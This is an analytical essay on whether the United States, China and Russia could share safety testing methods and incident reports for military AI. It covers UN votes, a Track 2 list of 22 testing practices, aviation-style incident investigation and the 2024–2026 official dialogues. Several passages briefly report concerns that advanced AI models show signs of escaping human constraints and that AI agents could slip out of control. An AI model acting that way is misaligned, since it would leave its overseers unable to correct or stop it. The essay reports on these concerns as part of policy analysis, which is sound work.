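In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva. According to the UN record, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, and China neither opposed it nor abstained. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution, but in explaining its 2025 vote it said it would reject any UN effort to assert control over AI.

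Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the exchanges took place in Geneva in June 2026 without the United States. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, but did not reach a consensus. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Countries exchanged opinions, and the resolution required only a written factual summary of them.

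On 30 October 2026 an Assembly committee backed a third resolution with 171 votes. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI, according to the South Korean government's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. A dialogue with a fixed agenda could at least return to the same question each year, such as how to define an incident.

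Separate UN talks cover autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the 128 states at a conference agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). In September, American and Russian diplomats at these talks removed wording that required AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way, according to Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources. If the report is right, the two countries removed the phrase that would have most supported testing, because a military can hardly show that a weapon is predictable without testing it.

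| Text | What states might share | Must anyone share it? | Position of the three powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | "Appropriate information" on how they apply the measures | Endorsing states promise to, but choose what to release | United States endorsed; China and Russia did not |
| REAIM *Pathways to Action* (2026) | Policies, risk assessment methods, lessons learned | No | None endorsed |
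| UN resolution on military AI (2025) | Views on risks, proposals and next steps | No | Russia and the United States opposed; China did not |

### How experts wrote the 22 model practices

In December 2024 a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a paper on testing military AI after nearly two years of discussion. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises it. Earlier meetings of the dialogue included academics and former officials with military, diplomatic, intelligence, business and legal backgrounds, some of them from Russia.

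DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes what appears to be a late stage of this work. One participant was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Around 2020 the experts were working on shared definitions, and the two sides misunderstood each other until they wrote their definitions down. For instance, where the Americans wrote "system", the Chinese term might translate as "platform". The experts then moved on to testing.

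They also acted out accidents. In one exercise, a fault in an algorithm caused an imaginary country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. The players soon realised that nobody would believe this explanation unless the weapon's owner had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness. A former senior American official said this was an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss broad principles. That is an American's account of what the Chinese experts thought, but the finished paper goes well beyond broad principles.

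The meetings could be tense. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a "75% safety level". The Americans asked whether he would accept a 25% risk of an accident, and he replied that it might mean one dead American. The former official thought this may have been a joke. The exchange suggests why a mixed group would struggle to agree on an acceptable error rate.

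Although the dialogue was unofficial, both governments could learn from it. The American participants met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to meet them again afterwards. They assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on them. The former official did not mind, because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would deliver the group's ideas faster.

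### What the practices cover

*AI MILITARY MODEL PRACTICES FOR TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation) gives a more detailed version of the list than the CNAS summary does.

Militaries must test a system with data from conditions as close as possible to those in which it will operate. They may add artificial data where real data are scarce, for instance when they can't get photographs of an enemy's ships. A test plan should state how much of the testing will take place in simulation, how realistic the simulation has to be, and how engineers will check its realism. This matters most for systems that an enemy will try to deceive. The military should test again before moving a system to a new environment. For example, a patrol drone that passed its trials over a cold, clear northern sea would need more trials before flying over a hazy strait.

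Tests should also cover rare situations and fail-safe modes, especially in high-risk lethal autonomous weapons. The list mentions "rollback", which means returning a system to an earlier, safer state. It does not define that state, so engineers would still have to decide what a drone should do after losing its radio link.

Under the practice on catastrophic errors, planners should identify the worst things that could go wrong and how to prevent, detect and repair them. The practice singles out strategic command and control systems, where a false warning could start a war. Red teams should challenge the reasoning behind a system's design and use, to find errors that its designers never considered. For systems built on generative AI, such as a language model that advises a commander, testers should confirm that errors stay within "negligible limits". The military has to state those limits clearly,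 but it sets them itself.

Other practices deal with relations between countries. Under these, governments should discuss with each other the lessons they have learned from developing and using military AI, including how testing reduces the risk of incidents. They should also consider training programmes that bring together engineers, officers, politicians and lawyers. Discussing lessons learned comes closest to sharing safety methods with a rival, but the text does not specify which lessons to share or when.

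The practice on incidents is more concrete. Governments should consider common standards for investigating serious incidents in exercises and operations. The standards could settle:

- how serious an incident must be to require an investigation, and whether foreigners may take part
- how investigators get access to classified information, and what they may publish
- how the military repairs the fault
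- how much it tells other countries

The former official thought this part of the guidelines could be practical and help make weapons safer. A country that has lost a ship wants to know that the weapon's owner will find the cause and keep similar weapons out of service until it has repaired them.

The final proposal on the list is that states publish parts of their approach to testing, such as legal review procedures, the criteria for judging how severe an accident is, and the criteria for deciding how rigorously to test safety-critical parts. This would go further than the Pentagon's directive, which does not explain how much testing is enough. A rival reading these criteria would learn how careful the publishing state was without learning how any weapon performed.

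### How specific they are, and who has adopted them

Someone writing a test plan could use the practices as a checklist, but could not carry out the plan from them, because they contain no error rates, sample sizes or deadlines. In the CNAS summary, only the first practice uses the word "must", and the one on incidents is worded so that governments need only "consider" standards. On the scale of levels of sharing, the list falls between policies and methods, and it reveals almost no military capability.

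Some of the paper's practices are substantive and would be hard to follow. Testing before every move to a new environment could delay a deployment by months, and careful treatment of systems that learn while in service would rule out some designs. The last practice recommends caution, pause and review until states have more experience, which conflicts with any policy of fielding AI as fast as possible. Chinese and American experts accepted all of these practices in the same document, so an official in either country could use its wording to propose them to the other.

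No government appears to have formally adopted the 22 practices. *Pathways to Action* covers several of the same subjects, including testing for defined uses, incident reporting and lessons learned. But these ideas were already common in American and British policy, so the overlap does not show that diplomats took them from the paper. The paper suggests that governments consider which practices could become part of a political or legal agreement.

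Track 2 work can influence officials even if governments never formally adopt it. One participant told DefenseScoop that AI was probably on the agenda when Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023 only because of earlier unofficial dialogues. Participants have an interest in believing this, and the claim is hard to check.

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, which has run since 2019, has taken up related problems. At its thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 members discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A shared definition matters because two militaries cannot report incidents to each other if they disagree about whether a drone that ignored an order was out of control.

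### Civil aviation as a model for incident reports

Civil aviation has a working system for exchanging accounts of failures, including between rivals. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative. The investigators look for causes in order to prevent another accident, and leave blame to the courts. They should send a preliminary report within 30 days, and warn other countries at once if they find an urgent fault.

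The former official in the Track 2 dialogue doubted that China would let the US National Transportation Safety Board examine a Chinese military accident. But after a civilian Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing 132 people, China let the board's investigators travel there and help to recover data from the flight recorders. Despite this cooperation, China had still not published a final report three years later.

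Parts of this system could carry over to military AI. If one state's drone sank a rival's supply ship, the rival could send an engineer to attend the investigation, and the state that launched the drone could be required to give the rival a first report within 30 days. It would be easier to answer honestly if both states agreed that the findings would not count as an admission of guilt.

Rival armed forces would lack an important incentive to tell each other about faults. Airlines worldwide fly the same aircraft, so a fault that kills passengers in China may kill passengers in the United States next month. Rival armed forces seldom use each other's drones, so the state that owns a faulty one may see no reason to tell anybody else. Governments also chose to apply the aviation rules, including those that admit foreign investigators, only to civil aircraft.

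### Why states close to war may refuse

A state that expects an attack may be slow to disclose an accident, as Iran was in January 2020. Hours after Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied responsibility for three days, then admitted the mistake and blamed human error. It took about six months to have the flight recorders read in France. Iran delayed even though international rules applied to the accident because the aircraft was civil.

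A government in that position has several reasons to say nothing. An enemy could learn from an honest account of the error how the air defences identify targets and how they fail. If the government withdraws a type of weapon for repairs, the enemy learns when that weapon is unavailable. The families of the dead may demand compensation, and the other side may use the admission as propaganda or as a reason to retaliate. Most of these risks increase in wartime, and an enemy that is already being attacked deliberately gains little from learning that one strike was an accident.

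Even so, Shoker and colleagues point out that Russia kept notifying the United States of missile launches after invading Ukraine in 2022. The two countries exchange these notices under a 1988 agreement, which requires at least 24 hours' warning of the date, the launch area and where the missile will land. The exchange continues partly because the notices contain so little. The United States would see the launch anyway, and Russia does not want it to mistake a test for an attack.

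A similar notice for AI could announce trials of armed autonomous drones near a disputed border. After an accident, a second short form could give the time and place, whether software had chosen the target, and whether the owner had grounded similar drones. It would omit the cause and any test data. The other side could check the grounding by satellite, and because the owner would give up the use of its drones, the grounding would be better evidence of an accident than a telephone call. China-US Focus doubts the value of a hotline for AI incidents because earlier crisis channels between China and the United States have worked poorly. Routine notices would not solve that problem, but they would give both militaries a reason to use the channel before a crisis, when a missed message does little harm.

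## Are China and Russia willing to cooperate?

China is willing to discuss AI safety and endorse general principles for military AI, but it has not publicly offered to exchange test methods or failure reports for its weapons. Russia has shown little interest even in talking about these subjects. American willingness has varied: in September 2026 President Trump agreed to a dialogue with China on AI risks, but about a week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

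### China's 2021 position paper

China presented its position paper on military AI in December 2021 at a UN conference on conventional weapons. Much of the paper concerns assurance, though it doesn't use that term. China asked countries to make military AI more reliable, improve how they assess its safety, and make sure people can halt a weapon at any time. It also asked them to sort military uses by risk and to avoid immature technology where a failure could do serious harm.

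An American official who proposed comparing ways to test an emergency stop could therefore quote China's own paper. But the paper does not explain how to decide when a technology is mature or how the PLA checks its weapons. China also used the paper to complain about the United States, asking the major powers not to seek absolute military advantage and calling for an end to artificial barriers to technology.

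### Geneva and Lima in 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement. The Americans described a candid discussion of how each country manages AI risks, and said they had raised China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and called the UN the main channel for governing AI. Neither government reported any discussion of how militaries test weapons.

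That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so the statement was new mainly for China. The two presidents also agreed that countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", which closely follows the wording of China's 2021 paper. China seems more willing to accept statements about its armed forces when it can supply the language.

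*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, credits the Geneva talks with producing the nuclear statement. The talks may have helped, but each government already wanted human control over the use of nuclear weapons for its own reasons. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning software that informs that decision, so a leader who ordered a launch because an AI system falsely reported an attack would still be complying with the statement.

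### The dialogue resumes

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, he and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China's announcement did not include an agenda. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called the planned talks on AI protocols one of the visit's three most important achievements and said he expected them to start within four to eight weeks.

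On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry announced that Chinese and American officials had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade talks are held often, and both presidents want them to succeed, which gives the AI dialogue some protection. But the officials who run them deal with tariffs and investment, and know little about how a drone behaves when it loses its radio link. A quarrel over tariffs could also stop the discussion of AI.

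When Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the Chinese and US governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Separately, their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also says the two sides will accelerate the military work.

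It is not obvious which channel Beijing would use if a Chinese drone sank an American ship by mistake. The United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and a sunken ship would surely qualify. But neither side has explained which incidents are serious enough to report or what a report would contain (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

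Future US-China talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Bessent seems to have had these dangers in mind rather than military AI. They are mostly problems with commercial AI models, and rivals can discuss them more easily than weapons because neither country has to reveal how its forces fight.

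### Trump's rejection in October

On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had rejected these calls despite progress at the September summit. Trump also announced a voluntary AI accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. At the summit, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

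Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had taken a slightly different position a few days earlier. Kratsios supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Under that position, the two countries may warn each other about dangers as long as neither accepts a limit on what it builds. Sharing safety methods would be acceptable because it doesn't restrict anyone's weapons. Trump's remarks leave less room for sharing, but he had evidently not cancelled the talks, since Bessent kept preparing for the next round.

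A Chinese official deciding whether to bring engineers to the next meeting would have found it hard to judge US intentions. Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted more cooperation than Trump had publicly endorsed, and he could not make promises for the Pentagon.

### Shenzhen in November

Bessent came closest to proposing an exchange of safety methods in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange practices for keeping human judgement in command of AI. A summary in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) is firmer than the speech, stating that the dialogue "will share testing methods".

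This is the most specific public reference to shared testing in any of the official talks since 2024. But "advanced models before their release" describes the products of companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, not targeting systems, which militaries field rather than release. Some of the test methods would also work on military systems, such as checking whether a model gives the same advice when asked the same question twice. The shared testing would not include sensors or weapon controls.

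Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three ways: as covering "any military decisions", as barring AI from acting autonomously in "major military actions", and as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

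The differences matter for a drone patrolling a disputed strait. Under the first version, a person would have to take part in every decision to fire. Under the last, it might be enough that an officer sent the drone out that morning. The drone could then mistake a supply ship for a missile boat and sink it without breaking the agreement, because firing one missile is unlikely to count as a major operation. Even the strictest version requires only that a person be "involved", so an operator who approves every suggestion would satisfy it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

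### Comparing the official accounts

| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | The two sides compared approaches to AI risk, and the United States raised Chinese misuse | The two sides exchanged views, and China objected to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | An "SI Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026" |
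| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions | Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control |

The US and Chinese accounts match on a military question only for the Lima meeting. The September accounts agree on almost everything except what to call the technology. The White House announced that both sides would call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list of outcomes uses "AI" throughout and contains no such agreement. The dates also differ slightly, since an exchange "by November" could take place in October.

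The gap is widest for the Shenzhen meeting. The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not say that Trump agreed to this, and it does not mention military decisions.

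Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately. China asked in 2021 for weapons to stay under human control, so Xi had no reason to object to the idea, and official Chinese accounts often leave out what foreign guests consider important. But a promise that only one side has announced is weak, and nothing in the published Chinese text requires the PLA to change anything after Shenzhen.

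### Whether the November exchange took place

Neither the US nor China appears to have announced a separate session of their AI dialogue by early December. On 17 November, two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the session as still due. It also noted that nobody had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

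Officials may have met in Shenzhen without publicity. Or the two governments may count the leaders' meeting as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. There is no public evidence that anyone there discussed testing, whether of commercial models or weapons. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What Chinese experts want, and how much they count

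Around the time of the May summit, several Chinese scholars proposed something close to sharing safety methods. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks a sweeping agreement with the United States is unrealistic. She prefers narrow subjects, including technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety. She also warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. One of her ideas is for the two countries to run the same accident scenario in parallel. They could then compare conclusions without letting foreigners watch their staff at work.

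Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to build on the Lima statement by bringing in other nuclear powers and writing more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to agree on what AI must never do there. These proposals deserve attention because CISS has taken part in unofficial talks with Americans for years and has former officials among its leaders. They show what a well-connected scholar can safely propose, but neither Xiao nor Sun has the authority to make the PLA open its test records.

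Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai lists incident reports, methods for evaluating models, and red teaming among the things China and the United States could exchange. Her main condition is reciprocity. She says China would not accept "being folded passively" into a system of risk assessment that the United States had designed alone. Cai does not speak for the government, but American officials should take her condition seriously because it suggests how Beijing might view a gift of American methods. Chinese officials could see a Pentagon testing manual as a standard by which Americans would later judge Chinese weapons, rather than as help. An exchange would avoid this problem if each side contributed one method.

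The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with close links to China's intelligence ministry, argued in May that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial disasters. It thinks only China and the United States have the resources to lead the world towards effective rules. CICIR's views are probably a better guide to official thinking than a professor's, but they may also reflect what the government wants foreigners to read.

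The Communist Party went further in November 2026, when its theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay called "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?". The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. An official who wants to discuss loss of control with Americans can now cite a Party text, which carries more weight inside the Chinese system than academic articles do. But the essay is about AI in general and doesn't commit the armed forces to anything.

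Many of the Chinese defence experts whose articles Sam Bresnick reviewed doubted that the PLA could test its AI adequately, and in July 2025 an article in the armed forces' newspaper warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately. Military authors know the weapons best, so this is good evidence that the PLA has a problem that outside testing methods could help solve, but it is weaker evidence that the PLA wants help from the United States. An engineer who complains in print about poor testing may be asking for a bigger budget, and the officers who decide on foreign contacts do not publish their reasons.

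### Why China holds back

Chinese officials have long preferred to be open about their intentions rather than their capabilities, and they defend secrecy as protection for the weaker side. The argument has some force, because a strong military that admits its drones fail in fog can rely on other weapons. A weaker one may have built its plans around those drones, and its enemy would learn to attack in fog. But the PLA has become much stronger since it first made this argument, and China's AI industry is now close behind America's. If weakness were the only reason for secrecy, China should by now be growing more open about how it tests weapons, but there is little sign of that.

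American chip controls add resentment, and the Commerce Department tightened them again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. After the meeting, Bessent said the best chip China could buy was still the H200, which he described as Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the large disputes that remained. Many in China suspect that Americans talk about AI safety to slow China down, and Cai warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. Still, China agreed to the dialogue while the controls were in force. The controls seem to limit what China will contribute to the talks more than they affect whether it attends.

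China also prefers the UN, where it has many supporters and the United States often stands nearly alone. On 28 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" and in the same answer asked for the UN to have a central role in governing AI. The UN is a poor place to share test methods, because anything shared with every member state also reaches North Korea. China has so far pursued both the UN route and dialogue with the United States, but if it insisted on using only the UN for such exchanges, it would in effect be refusing them.

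The fear that talks are used to gather intelligence may be the hardest to overcome, because it is partly correct. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 former American officials defended the renewed dialogue by arguing that it would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument is a sensible way to win over sceptics in Congress, but it also gives China's security services a strong reason to send diplomats and keep weapons engineers at home. Past experience also supports the suspicion, because American scientists gathered intelligence on their visits to Chinese nuclear sites in the 1990s.

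### Why Americans doubt China's good faith

American sceptics start with the difference between what China says about autonomous weapons and what it builds. In 2018 China called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. The weapon had to be lethal, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, free of human control throughout its mission, and able to learn beyond what people expected. The ban would not cover a patrol drone with an off switch, for example. The researcher Elsa Kania noted that China's air force publicised a contest for intelligent drone swarms on the same day that China announced this position.

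China could point out that the United States also promotes responsible use of military AI while building autonomous weapons and opposing a ban. But the Pentagon has published the procedure it uses to review its weapons. American officials have no Chinese equivalent to examine, so they have to take China's 2021 position paper on trust.

Sceptics can also point to how China has treated earlier channels. It suspended several sets of military talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China tends to cut off communication when it is angry. If it did the same with a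 channel for AI incidents, the channel would be closed during a crisis, when one side might need to explain why a drone had fired.

China may not want encounters with American forces to be safe. In 2014 the two militaries agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 dangerous Chinese interceptions of its aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the whole previous decade. American officials say Chinese counterparts have compared safety rules to a seat belt for a speeding driver. By this reasoning, which is a form of the risk compensation argument, the United States would patrol closer to China's coast if collisions became less likely.

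China may want its encounters with American forces to stay frightening. This is a serious objection to sharing safety methods, but it applies more to pilots than to software. A government that orders a pilot to fly dangerously close to an American aircraft is choosing how much danger to create. It has no such control if a drone misreads a ship in haze and fires, and that accident could start a war when China's leaders don't want one. China can therefore want reliable control over its weapons even if it wants the encounters to stay frightening.

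Bessent has both warned about China and defended cooperating with it. He told an audience in New York to have "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026). After Shenzhen, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, but he insisted in the same interview that competition would not affect the agreement on human involvement. That is plausible for a pledge that requires neither side to give anything up, but it would be much less so for an exchange of test methods, which could help the laboratories and armies that Bessent wants to stay ahead of.

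### Russia

Russia is a much less likely partner. It argues that existing international law already covers military AI, and has voted against further discussion of the subject at the UN. The Netherlands did not invite it to the first summit on responsible military AI in 2023. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, the only other nuclear power recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty, does not appear to have done so. Widening the Lima statement, as Sun proposes, would therefore be most valuable if Russia joined.

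The war in Ukraine gives Russia very strong reasons for secrecy. Both armies have used drones with software that can follow a target after jamming cuts the radio link, and each has studied the other's wreckage for weaknesses. If Russia told the United States how such a drone fails, it would expect Washington to pass the information to Kyiv, which could use it in battle within days. The war also gives the United States a reason to withhold its methods, since better-tested Russian drones would kill more Ukrainians. Sending methods to China carries some of the same risk, because China could pass them to Russia.

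The people who might have worked around these obstacles have mostly lost touch. Russia ended most joint work on nuclear security at the end of 2014, after the United States restricted scientific contacts over Crimea. In 2016 it also suspended an agreement on nuclear research between the two countries' laboratories. Many of the engineers who came to trust each other in the 1990s have retired or died, and their successors have had few chances to meet. Russia still notifies the United States of missile launches, but there is no sign that it has proposed similar notices for drones.
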